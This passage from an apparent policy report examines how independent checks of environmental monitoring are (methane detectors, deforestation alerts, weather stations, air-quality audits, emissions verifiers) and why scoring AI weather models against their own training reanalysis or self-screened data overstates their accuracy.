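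*Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test in France of eight commercial systems, including satellites, drones and fixed monitors. False alarm rates ranged from 0 to 11%. The slope relating estimated to true emissions ranged from 0.09 to 1.13, where 1 is ideal. At a slope of 0.09, an extra 100 kg an hour of real emissions raises the estimate by only 9 kg an hour. The systems tended to underestimate emissions, and weak or changeable winds made the results worse. A city that hires one of these companies should ask for that company's test results, because performance varied too widely for an average to be very useful.

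AI detectors need the same kind of test. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes a model trained on synthetic plumes inserted into real satellite images. Its developers tested it on seven controlled releases from Stanford's experiments in Arizona, too few to give a precise detection rate. They also compared the light spectrum of each detected plume with the spectrum predicted by physics for methane. They call this independent verification, and it can catch false detections, such as a roof mistaken for a leak. But the check uses the same image, so any fault in the instrument would affect it too.

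Other comparisons separate the sources of error. Data Foundation's *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification Intercomparison Analysis* (2026) compares nine methods on data from one satellite instrument, EnMAP, so differences between the results come from the analysis. *Coordinated satellite, aircraft, and ground-based observations of a large transient methane release* compares instruments instead, using observations of gas from the same pipeline by nine satellites, two aircraft and a truck.

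### Forests: alerts, sharper images and fines

Brazil's space research institute, INPE, monitors the Amazon with two systems. DETER produces frequent alerts from fairly coarse images, with pixels about 60 metres across, and INPE passes the alerts to the federal enforcement agency, IBAMA. PRODES maps clearing once a year from sharper images and supplies the official deforestation rate. Human interpreters have traditionally done much of the image analysis for both. Global alert systems rely more on AI, and some use decision trees to compare each new image with how the forest looked before.

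MapBiomas, a Brazilian network of non-profit groups, universities and companies, collects and checks alerts from DETER and other systems. Its analysts compare images with pixels only a few metres across, taken before and after the suspected clearing. They discard false alerts and redraw the boundaries of real ones. Software then overlays property boundaries and clearing permits to produce a report on each case. The analysts need a cloud-free image, which can take weeks or months to obtain in the rainy season.

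IBAMA can use this evidence to embargo land without visiting it, and an embargo can cut the owner off from rural credit. A false alert could therefore harm a farmer who has cleared nothing, so confirming alerts matters more here than for a map of national trends.

Economists who studied the Amazon found that when clouds hid more of a municipality from DETER, Brazil's satellite alert system, the environmental agency IBAMA issued fewer fines there and clearing increased. Verifiers who review only existing alerts will miss clearing that never triggered one.

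Automated alerts can be accurate without human review. In a random sample of places in the Congo Basin, researchers found that about 98% of radar-based alerts were real disturbances and that the alerts had caught about 95% of the disturbances. Radar works through cloud, and the system waits for further passes before it confirms an alert. It can wait because a cleared patch stays visible for months, whereas a methane plume may be gone by the next pass. These figures are far better than the one in eleven for methane flags, though they do not apply to Brazil's alerts.

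PRODES also helps defend DETER's data against political pressure. In 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro disputed DETER data that showed a surge in clearing, and the government dismissed INPE's director. PRODES later put that year's clearing at about 10,100 km², a rise of about a third. PRODES used different images and a slower method, but the check was not fully independent because INPE runs both systems.

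### Weather stations: a forecast as the comparison

National weather services run the weather stations, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) coordinates checks on them through its data quality monitoring system. Several large forecasting centres, including the European centre ECMWF and the national centres of Germany, Japan and the United States, report on the stations every six hours.

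The first check is whether the expected readings arrived, which requires only a list of stations and their schedules. For accuracy, a centre compares each reading of pressure, temperature, humidity or wind with its own short-range forecast for that place and time:

departure = observation − forecast.

If a pressure sensor reads 4 hPa above the forecast day after day, while nearby stations match their forecasts, the sensor or its recorded altitude is probably wrong. A WMO regional centre then opens a case with the national service, which investigates and reports back. The flag may appear within a day, but a repair can take months if the station is remote or short of parts. The national service also confirms the fault, which remains only suspected until someone visits the site.

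The forecast works well for finding large errors because it combines readings from thousands of instruments. It is less reliable where stations are sparse, because it may have started from the suspect station's own earlier readings. A slow drift in those readings could then shift the forecast in the same direction. Agreement among the centres is weaker evidence than it seems, because they receive many of the same observations. ECMWF uses machine learning to help detect and classify unusual departures, which can save staff time but does not make the forecast more independent of the stations.

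### Ambient air: a second sampler and a second laboratory

State and local agencies run most US air monitors, and EPA's performance evaluation programme sends auditors to check them without waiting for a suspicious reading. The auditors run their own PM2.5 sampler beside the agency's monitor for 24 hours, and a separate laboratory weighs the filter. The result takes weeks, so the audit is useful for correcting a record but comes too late to stop a bad decision that day.

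An agency with more than five sites needs eight valid audits a year, and a smaller one needs five. Each monitor must be audited at least once every six years. The programme estimates the average bias across the agency's whole network, with the goal of keeping it within 10%. If individual audit results have a standard deviation of 10%, eight audits give a 95% confidence interval of about ±8%. That is enough to detect a network that reads 20% high, but not one that reads 5% high. Three years of audits would narrow the interval to about ±4%.

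One day in six years provides little information about any single monitor, so the agencies also need the flow checks and paired monitors that federal rules require.

The Teledyne T640, a widely used monitor that measures scattered light, tended to read higher than samplers that weigh particles collected on filters. In 2024, EPA used comparisons between the two to adjust past T640 readings in the official record.

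The audits of the stations involve no AI. An AI system such as the city controller later learns from the stations' data, but the audits do not test its estimates for the streets between stations.

### National emissions and the air above them

A national greenhouse gas inventory is mostly a calculation. To estimate leaks of the coolant HFC-134a from car air conditioners, for example, a government multiplies the number of cars by the amount of coolant in each and the fraction that leaks each year. If the leak rate is wrong, the estimate will be wrong even if the car statistics are accurate.

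Atmospheric measurements can be used to check the emissions reported in an inventory. Stations record the concentration of the gas, a weather model traces where the air came from, and a computer finds the emissions that best explain the readings. The United Kingdom does this regularly. Its atmospheric estimates of HFC-134a emissions were well below the inventory's, and the inventory team revised its assumptions about refrigeration and air conditioning, which lowered the reported emissions.

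HFC-134a emissions are easy to estimate from atmospheric measurements because the gas has no significant natural sources. Methane estimates must also distinguish leaks from wetland emissions, and carbon dioxide estimates must account for the gas that plants absorb and release. An error in the weather model can attribute emissions to the wrong country, so a mismatch between the estimate and the inventory is a reason to re-examine the inventory but doesn't prove it wrong.

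### Capacity lost since 2025

Several independent sources of data have disappeared or shrunk. The non-profit Environmental Defense Fund launched the MethaneSAT satellite in March 2024 to measure methane across whole oil and gas regions, but it failed in June 2025. Other satellites can still find individual large leaks, but MethaneSAT was designed to capture the many small ones that add up across a region.

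In March 2025, the US State Department stopped publishing air quality readings from its embassies and consulates. Those readings had given cities such as Delhi a comparison that the host government did not control. The US National Weather Service also cut or suspended balloon launches at about ten sites that spring because of staff shortages. Fewer launches mean less independent information about the upper air for forecasts, including those that WMO uses to check other stations.

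In September 2025, the EPA proposed ending annual greenhouse gas reports for most of the roughly 8,000 facilities that file them. Companies prepare these reports themselves, so they are not an independent check. But without them, outsiders would have no officially reported figure to compare with a satellite estimate of a plant's emissions.

The table compares the checks in the five respects used earlier for the city controller, rating each check against the data or system it examines.

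| Check | Instrument | Operator | Payer | Training data | Physical principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP analysts reviewing AI methane flags | Mostly dependent: usually the same image | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent: their decisions train the model | Dependent |
| Blind methane release | Independent: flow meter | Independent | Varies by test | Independent if the model never trained on the releases | Independent |
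| MapBiomas review of DETER alerts | Independent: sharper satellite images | Independent | Independent | Partly: starts from DETER's alerts | Mostly dependent: also reflected sunlight |
| WMO station monitoring | Partly: forecast may include the station's past readings | Independent | Mostly independent | Dependent where the forecast uses the station | Partly: many instruments and a physical model |
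| US PM2.5 performance audit | Independent | Independent | Partly: EPA also helps fund the network | Independent | Independent for optical monitors, dependent for filter samplers |
| UK atmospheric check of its inventory | Independent | Independent | Dependent: government funds both | Partly: may use the inventory as a starting estimate | Independent |

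## Who carries out the audit and who pays for it

Factories, airlines and sellers of carbon credits usually choose and pay the auditors who check their environmental data. A city would do the same if it hired a university to test its sensors. Even an auditor with excellent instruments and no other formal tie to the client may expect to lose the next contract if it reports an unwelcome result.

### The Gujarat trial

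*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how much this arrangement matters. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which visits in three seasons and measures the pollution in their waste water and chimney gas. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the auditors' incentives at randomly chosen plants.

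The existing scheme had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

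The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, four things changed:

- Assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Pay: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever they reported.
- Repeat checks: engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same spots for a random 20% of readings, typically ten days after the audit.
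- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The table compares the two sets of readings. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

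| Readings | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Particles just below the limit, old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Particles just below the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, old rules | About 85% | 56% |
| All pollutants within the limit, new rules | About 67% | About 62% |

Under the old rules, 59% of the repeat particle readings were above the limit. If the original readings had clustered just below it because plants clean up only as much as the law requires, the repeat readings would have clustered there too.

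The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from selecting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just over the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations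 if the most extreme readings are capped.

Because the trial tested the four changes together, it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for instance, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. They estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant, and tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran for longer.

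India has since adopted random assignment nationally, at least on paper. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules in August 2025 under which auditors will be matched to projects at random, but it left fees to later guidelines. Two other clauses in the rules still refer to audits assigned by the project's own developer.

When clients choose who monitors them, a monitoring company may falsify data to win their business, as a criminal case in Chongqing, China, shows. The company issued 167 false reports between 2021 and 2023, according to 凤凰网's *重庆一公司伪造167份监测报告，三人获刑！* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its staff swapped samples, moved sampling points and falsified times. The reports brought in about 640,000 yuan, or less than 4,000 yuan each. Xinhua reports that China, in its national campaign against such fraud, asks monitoring agencies to inspect themselves and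 list their own problems, backed by official spot checks.

### What automation changed in China

Automation reduces the number of people who could distort a reading. Chinese cities used to collect their own air data and send it to the central government, which judged city leaders partly on pollution. From about 2012, the government connected the stations to a system that transmits readings in real time and raises an alert when nearby stations disagree. The instruments for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, but a valid daily mean now needed 20 hours of data instead of 12, which left less room to drop the dirtiest hours.

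*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after the switch to automated monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 µg/m³, or 35% of the average after automation, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had probably not changed. The old reports had therefore left out about a third of the particles. The researchers found under-reporting in 33 of the 74 cities they analysed separately, and it tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

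Automation made it harder to change a reading after the instrument had produced it, but officials could still interfere with the air going in. In early 2016, staff in two districts of Xi'an stuffed the samplers with cotton, which filtered out particles before the instruments could measure them. In one district they had secretly copied the station's key. A court sentenced seven people to between 15 and 22 months in prison, according to Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017). One district's director said he was under "immense pressure" because performance reviews depended on pollution readings.

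The China Daily article *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018) reports that people in Linfen tampered with six stations more than 100 times in a year. A court sentenced 16 people. In both cities, central analysts had noticed abnormal readings, so comparing data exposed tampering that automation had not prevented.

In 2016, before the Linfen case, the central government also took the stations away from local officials and handed them to six private companies, which it selected and paid itself. But staff of the company running Linfen's stations were among those punished, according to Yang's *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026).

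Cities could still offer these companies other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the probability that a city had given a contract to the company running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, reported pollution fell but pollution measured by satellite did not. The paper estimates that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in those cities.

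Yang questions how much of this was collusion. A city may hire the company because it already works nearby and is easier to manage. The satellite data also average over areas about 10 km across, so if a city moves a polluting business a few kilometres away from a station, the station will correctly record a fall in pollution that the satellite data don't show. Cities do seem to focus their efforts near stations. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. Residents near the station benefit, but an AI system trained on its readings could underestimate pollution elsewhere.

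### Days without a monitor

A monitoring schedule can have a similar effect. Some US stations measure fine particles only every third, sixth or twelfth day, on dates that the EPA used to publish in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study the six-day schedule and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days. The gap came from short-term reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

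The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution averaged 9% higher on days when stations that sample every third day were off. Suppose such a station reports an annual mean of 8.7 µg/m³, below the US limit of 9. If the air is 9% dirtier on the other two days, the true mean is about 9.2 and the area exceeds the limit.

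The inspectors did not find deliberate wrongdoing at any particular site. Even at stations meant to run daily, pollution was 4% higher when the monitors were offline. This might be because equipment fails in bad conditions or because local governments switch monitors off, a possibility that *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* investigates. EPA agreed to share the schedule only with monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and to screen stations regularly against other measurements. Restricting the schedule makes it harder for a factory to time its emissions, but the local agency still knows the dates.

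### Emissions verifiers and carbon credits

A power station or factory in the EU's emissions trading system must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, so it saves the price of an allowance for each tonne it doesn't report. An accredited verifier has to approve the operator's annual emissions report. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, as in the old Gujarat scheme, but a national accreditation body supervises the verifier and can suspend it.

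The verifier must be reasonably sure that the report has no material misstatement. Errors normally count as material above 5% of reported emissions, or 2% for plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. At a plant reporting 400,000 tonnes, the threshold is 20,000 tonnes, worth €1.5 million at €75 per tonne. Operators must correct even small errors that the verifier finds, so the threshold mainly affects how thoroughly the verifier checks. Rules on rotating auditors are limited. For airlines, for example, the lead auditor must take a three-year break after several years with one client, but the verification company can keep the contract.

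Most plants calculate their emissions from the amount of fuel they burn and its carbon content. The verifier can compare the plant's figures with invoices from the fuel supplier, which has no reason to understate what it sold. Plants that instead measure carbon dioxide in the stack need reference tests similar to the relative accuracy test.

Carbon credits are checked by similar auditors, but the job is harder. A credit represents one tonne of emissions that a project claims to have avoided or removed. The project's developer hires and pays the verifier. Verra, the largest voluntary crediting programme, sets a materiality threshold of 5%, or 1% for large projects. It also limits a verifier to six consecutive years of a project's results.

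These rules have not prevented extensive over-crediting. In 2024, researchers combined earlier studies of more than 2,000 projects and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The main weakness is often the baseline, a forecast of what would have happened without the project. If a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares of forest would be cleared and only 200 are cleared, the project earns credits for saving 800 hectares. But if only 250 hectares would have been cleared without the project, it saved 50. The verifier could measure the 200 cleared hectares perfectly and still approve 16 times as many credits as were justified.

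Verra disputes the studies of forest projects, arguing that the comparison areas can miss threats specific to a project's location. In 2023 it introduced a method in which Verra, rather than the developer, supplies the baseline data. Verification companies argue that their reputation and accreditation are worth more to them than any one client. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, but false reporting was still widespread. The companies have a stronger case on baselines, because if the approved method gives a bad forecast, a verifier who follows it correctly will approve the same excess credits whoever pays.

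### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets data requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles are especially relevant to environmental data:

- Article 10 covers data for training, validation and testing. Developers must record where the data came from, look for gaps and biases, and make the data representative and as free of errors as possible.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that people can trace how it operated.
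- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

A different article covers live sensor readings. It makes the organisation using the system responsible for ensuring that input data are relevant and representative, to the extent that it controls those data.

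The Act does not require independent checks of sensor data. For most listed high-risk uses, including infrastructure, developers assess their own compliance. An outside body may have to assess AI built into a regulated product such as a machine, but it would not routinely test whether a sensor in the street reads correctly. Authorities can demand documents and data when they investigate a system.

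Many environmental systems fall outside these duties because environmental monitoring is not itself a listed high-risk use. The list includes safety components used to manage road traffic or supply water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that closes a valve after detecting a leak in a gas network would probably qualify, but an ordinary weather model or a satellite search for methane probably would not. The city controller is a borderline case because it restricts traffic to protect health but does not make the roads safer.

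The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, logs will generally have to be kept for at least six months, so an auditor who comes once a year could find half the year's logs gone.

### Designing the city's audit

The city can arrange a stronger audit than the law requires. A regional body could keep a list of qualified laboratories and choose the city's auditor from it at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's systems, as an auditor of an AI controller probably would.

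The city would pay a fixed fee into a common pool before the draw. The fee must cover the real cost of the fieldwork, or auditors will be tempted to invent readings. The auditor should also accept no other work from the city during the assignment or for a year or two afterwards. China did not impose such a ban on its six companies, and Fisman and colleagues speculate that one might have discouraged them from bidding. A ban could also discourage bidders in a small city with few laboratories nearby.

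A second team should repeat some of the auditor's measurements. If each reading has a 20% chance of being repeated, the team has a 67% chance of repeating at least one of five falsified readings (1 − 0.8⁵). One disagreement is weak evidence of falsification, because pollution may have changed between visits. If honest differences average zero with a standard deviation of 8 µg/m³, the average over 25 independent repeats has a standard error of 1.6 µg/m³. An auditor who regularly took 5 µg/m³ off the readings would then be detectable. Measuring at the same time as the auditor would make the comparison more precise, but the auditor would then know which readings the second team was checking.

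The city should publish the results but keep the dates of future checks secret. Publication can create pressure for better data. From 2008, the US embassy in Beijing published hourly particle readings that were typically higher than official figures, and Greenstone and colleagues describe the resulting public doubts as part of the background to automation. India's new rules, by contrast, treat an auditor's unauthorised disclosure of confidential project information as misconduct. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

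The auditor also needs the raw data. In the Chongqing case, samplers had visited every site, so the reports looked plausible. Investigators found out what the staff had done there by comparing the original sampling records with motorway checkpoint data, clients' gate logs and the suspects' phones. The city's contract should give the auditor the signed, uncorrected readings, including those the system rejected, and the calibration records and controller's logs. India's rules grant auditors access to sites and documents when a government body assigns the audit, but do not clearly do so when the developer assigns it.

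## Why a system's own products are a poor yardstick

An auditor who has obtained the city's readings and logs still has to choose what to compare the controller's estimates with. Suppose the controller also forecasts tomorrow's PM2.5 for every grid cell, and the city wants to know how good those forecasts are. Three convenient yardsticks tend to make them look better than they are:

- The controller's own output, such as the pollution map it produces the next day.
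- The kind of data it learned from, such as a later year of the map archive that the city used for training.
- Data that it cleaned, such as sensor readings after the controller has removed implausible values and filled the gaps.

The best evidence on these problems comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can compare such scores with readings from thousands of stations.

### Scoring a forecast against the system's own analysis

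Weather centres start each forecast from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere on a grid. Software produces it by correcting the previous short forecast with new observations. For a single temperature, the calculation is

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast),

where K is the forecast's error variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's error variances. If the forecast is 20 °C with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer reads 24 °C with an error variance of 3, then K is 1/4 and the analysis is 21 °C. Without an observation, the analysis is simply the forecast.

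Centres often score forecasts against later analyses because these cover the whole grid. But an analysis contains a forecast from the same model, so the two tend to be wrong in the same direction. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020), in *“Twin-analysis” verification*, give the formula for the resulting score:

(measured error)² = F² + A² − 2ρFA,

where F is the typical error of the forecast, A is that of the analysis and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If F is 2 °C, A is 1.5 °C and ρ is 0.8, the measured error is only 1.2 °C. A system that ignored every observation would get a perfect score, because its analysis would be identical to its forecast. Conversely, adding observations in a poorly observed region can make the score worse even when the forecasts fit the observations better.

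To test how much this matters, Hotta and colleagues ran Japan's operational system twice with the same observations but independent starting states. They scored forecasts from the first run against analyses from the second. The scores were significantly worse than those against the first run's own analyses for forecasts up to about two days ahead, and for some quantities the difference lasted three days or more. For one measure of the one-day forecast, the difference was about as large as the effect of adding or removing a satellite instrument. The two runs still shared the model's biases, so the ordinary scores probably overstated the forecasts' accuracy by more than this comparison suggests.

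Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015), in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, suggest scoring forecasts against a randomly chosen member of a group of slightly different analyses. This gives the true error only under strict conditions. One is that the system weights its observations optimally, which would be hard to confirm from inside the system.

### Training and testing on the same reanalysis

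A reanalysis repeats the cycle of forecast and correction over past decades, using one modern model throughout. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2020) describes the result as "maps without gaps" and warns that it is less certain where observations are sparse. In those places, more of the map comes from the forecasting model. Almost all AI weather models have learned at least partly from one reanalysis, ERA5.

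Developers usually train a model on some years of ERA5 and test it on a later year, which has the same lasting errors. If ERA5 is always 2 °C too warm in a certain valley, a model that copies the mistake gets a perfect score there, and a model that predicts the real temperature appears to be 2 °C wrong.

Storm Egon, which hit France in January 2017, shows how large such errors can be. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues) reports that the strongest observed gust was 40.6 m/s, while ERA5 gives 32.7 m/s. A forecast of 32.7 m/s would therefore match ERA5 exactly but be 7.9 m/s too low. ERA5's successor, ERA6, has a finer grid and gives 38.7 m/s. ECMWF expects to publish the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027. Models trained on ERA6 should inherit smaller errors, but testing them against ERA6 still won't reveal those errors.

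The choice of yardstick can change how two models compare. An early study, *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (Ramavajjala and Mitra, 2023), tested a version of the AI model FourCastNet against ECMWF's physics-based model. FourCastNet did better when ERA5 was used as the truth, but the two performed almost identically against weather stations. Part of this change may be due to the coarser starting data that Ramavajjala and Mitra gave FourCastNet in the station test to imitate real-time conditions.

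*MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) tested seven AI models over India, using 458 weather stations and forecasts for 2022. Average errors in temperature and wind were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5, and about twice as large for forecasts 15 days ahead. Six of the models scored best against ERA5. The seventh, Aurora, whose sixteen training datasets included ERA5, scored best against another of them, ECMWF's operational forecasts. Two models' rainfall predictions also matched ERA5 more closely than they matched India's rain gauges, although ERA5 uses no precipitation data from India.

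*RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 11,539 stations worldwide, using data from 2025 that none of the models had seen in training. ERA5 itself typically differed from the stations by 2.14 °C for temperature and 1.97 m/s for wind speed. The table shows typical temperature errors, in °C, for four of the AI models.

| Model | One day ahead, against ERA5 | One day ahead, against stations | Ten days ahead, against ERA5 | Ten days ahead, against stations |
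|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS (ECMWF) | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.60 | 4.16 |
| FengWu | 0.71 | 2.29 | 2.28 | 3.90 |
| GraphCast | 0.70 | 2.33 | 2.75 | 4.28 |
| Stormer | 1.09 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 4.25 |

Most of AIFS's one-day forecast error against stations seems to come from the 2.14 °C gap between ERA5 and the stations. AIFS differs from ERA5 by 0.72 °C. If these two differences were unrelated, they would combine to √(0.72² + 2.14²) = 2.26 °C, close to the measured 2.28 °C. Training AIFS to match ERA5 more closely would therefore do little to improve its one-day forecasts at stations.

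The same calculation gives 3.4 °C for ten days ahead, well below the measured 4.16 °C. This may be because the ERA5 score covers the whole globe, including oceans, where air temperature is usually easier to predict, while most of the stations are on land. If so, the close match for one day may be partly a coincidence.

The choice of yardstick affects the size of the errors more than the order of the models. On both yardsticks, Stormer is the worst of the four models one day ahead and FengWu is the best ten days ahead. ERA5 scores are therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between these models. But a score of 0.7 °C would lead a road manager deciding whether to salt the roads on a forecast of 2 °C to dangerously underestimate the possible error.

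The errors may be even larger in places with few observations. In *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations*, Guk (2026) compared monthly average wind speeds from GraphCast's one-day forecasts, ERA5 and four Antarctic stations. GraphCast was close to ERA5 at all four stations, but ERA5 was far from the observations, and at three stations GraphCast was even farther. Guk calls the findings preliminary because there were so few stations.

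Comparing the model, the reanalysis and the observations is more informative than a single score. Wahl (2026), in *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models*, argues that a model trained on a reanalysis should have about the same errors against observations as the reanalysis. If its errors are larger, it may have reproduced the reanalysis poorly. If they are smaller, the checker should ask where the extra information came from. Wahl separates the variation in station temperatures that both the model and the reanalysis explain from the variation that only one explains.

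Using the same score for training and testing creates a similar problem. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) warns that many AI systems are trained on the scores that forecasters use to judge them, and that some of these scores favour forecasts that are too smooth. Suppose a deep storm is equally likely to be in either of two places. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a weak storm in both, which is certain to be wrong. In Li and colleagues' tests on tropical cyclones, all seven models made the storms too weak on average, with central pressures 10 to 40 hPa too high, though coarse grids also contribute to this error.

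### How much of the gap is the model's fault

Stations are an imperfect yardstick too. A thermometer measures the air at one point, while a cell in these models' grids is about 28 km from north to south. Instruments also have errors. Rain gauges, for example, often miss rain in strong wind. Stations are sparse over oceans, deserts and parts of Africa and South America, so a score based only on stations barely covers those areas. A reanalysis covers them, which is a good reason to keep using it alongside stations.

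The difference between the true value at a point and the true average over its grid cell is called representativeness error. If the errors are unrelated,

(gap)² = (model error)² + (representativeness error)² + (instrument error)².

A checker can estimate the last two terms together in a grid cell that contains several stations:

1. Correct each reading for height. Air typically cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre, so a station 200 m above the cell's average height should be about 1.3 °C colder than the average.
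2. For each hour, calculate the variance of the corrected readings around their mean.
3. Average these variances over many hours and subtract the result from the squared gap.

Suppose the typical gap between forecast and stations is 2.3 °C, and the stations typically differ from their mean by 1.5 °C. The model error is then √(2.3² − 1.5²) = 1.7 °C. Without the correction, the checker would have attributed the full 2.3 °C to model error.

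Bowler and colleagues note that forecasters have successfully subtracted estimated observation error in this way, but that such errors are often poorly known. If all the stations in a cell are at the bottom of the same valley, their readings will differ too little from one another, and too much of the error will be attributed to the model. The same happens if all the thermometers read 1 °C too high.

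Representativeness error affects models on the same grid equally, so Ramavajjala and Mitra consider their comparison fair. But it also makes real differences between models look smaller. If two models have true errors of 1 °C and 1.5 °C and the representativeness error is 2 °C, the measured errors are 2.2 °C and 2.5 °C. The second model's true error is 50% larger, but its measured error is only 12% larger. FourCastNet's tie with the ECMWF model could have hidden a small real advantage for either model.

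Whether to subtract representativeness error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Subtracting it makes sense when judging the model's developers, who promised only an average over a grid cell. But a fruit grower who needs to know whether one orchard will freeze is affected by the full difference between the forecast and the orchard's actual temperature, whatever its cause.

### Rejecting observations that disagree with the model

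Researchers need to remove absurd values from station data before scoring a forecast. The simplest way is to discard readings that differ too much from a reanalysis, but this can also discard evidence that the reanalysis is wrong.

Li and colleagues screened their station data by dividing each reading by the ERA5 value for the same place and time. If the ratio exceeded 6 for temperature in °C, or 7 for wind speed, they replaced the reading with the ERA5 value. The table applies this rule to some invented readings.

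| Station reading | ERA5 value | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 7 | Replaced with 0.5 °C |
| 100 °C | 30 °C | 3.3 | Kept |
| −30 °C | 2 °C | −15 | Kept |
| 16 m/s | 2 m/s | 8 | Replaced with 2 m/s |

Because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, the rule is very strict near freezing and very lenient on hot days. It can therefore replace a plausible reading near freezing and keep an impossible one in summer. It also removes readings of strong wind where ERA5 shows almost none, as might happen in a valley too narrow for ERA5's grid to represent.

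Each replaced reading then matches ERA5, which makes ERA5 and the models trained on it look more accurate than they are. The effect on the global average is probably small. If the rule had replaced 1% of the temperature readings, and the originals were correct and 6 °C away from ERA5, restoring them would raise the typical gap only from 2.14 °C to 2.22 °C. At a single windy station, however, the rule could remove most of the evidence that ERA5 is wrong.

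Ramavajjala and Mitra used a safer rule, discarding temperatures that differed from ERA5 by more than 20 °C. This limit is equally strict in all seasons and does not create false agreement, but it kept any ERA5 temperature error larger than 20 °C out of their results.

The city could face the same problem with a much tighter limit. If the controller discards every sensor reading more than 10 µg/m³ from its own estimate, no remaining difference can exceed 10 µg/m³, however bad the estimate is. Filling gaps with the controller's estimates lowers the measured error further, because those hours show zero error. If the real typical error is 5 µg/m³ and a fifth of the hours are filled, the measured error would be √(0.8 × 5²) = 4.5 µg/m³.

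To avoid this, the city should leave filled values out of the score, publish the number of rejected readings, and calculate the score both with and without those readings. It can screen readings using evidence that does not come from the controller, such as a failed fan or a disagreement between two particle counters in the same unit.

### The flagged ozone readings over Antarctica

NASA's software flagged low ozone readings over Antarctica without deleting them, and NASA scientists noticed them, but a British team published first on the ozone hole. A well-known but inaccurate version is that NASA's automatic screening threw the readings away, so British scientists discovered the hole first.

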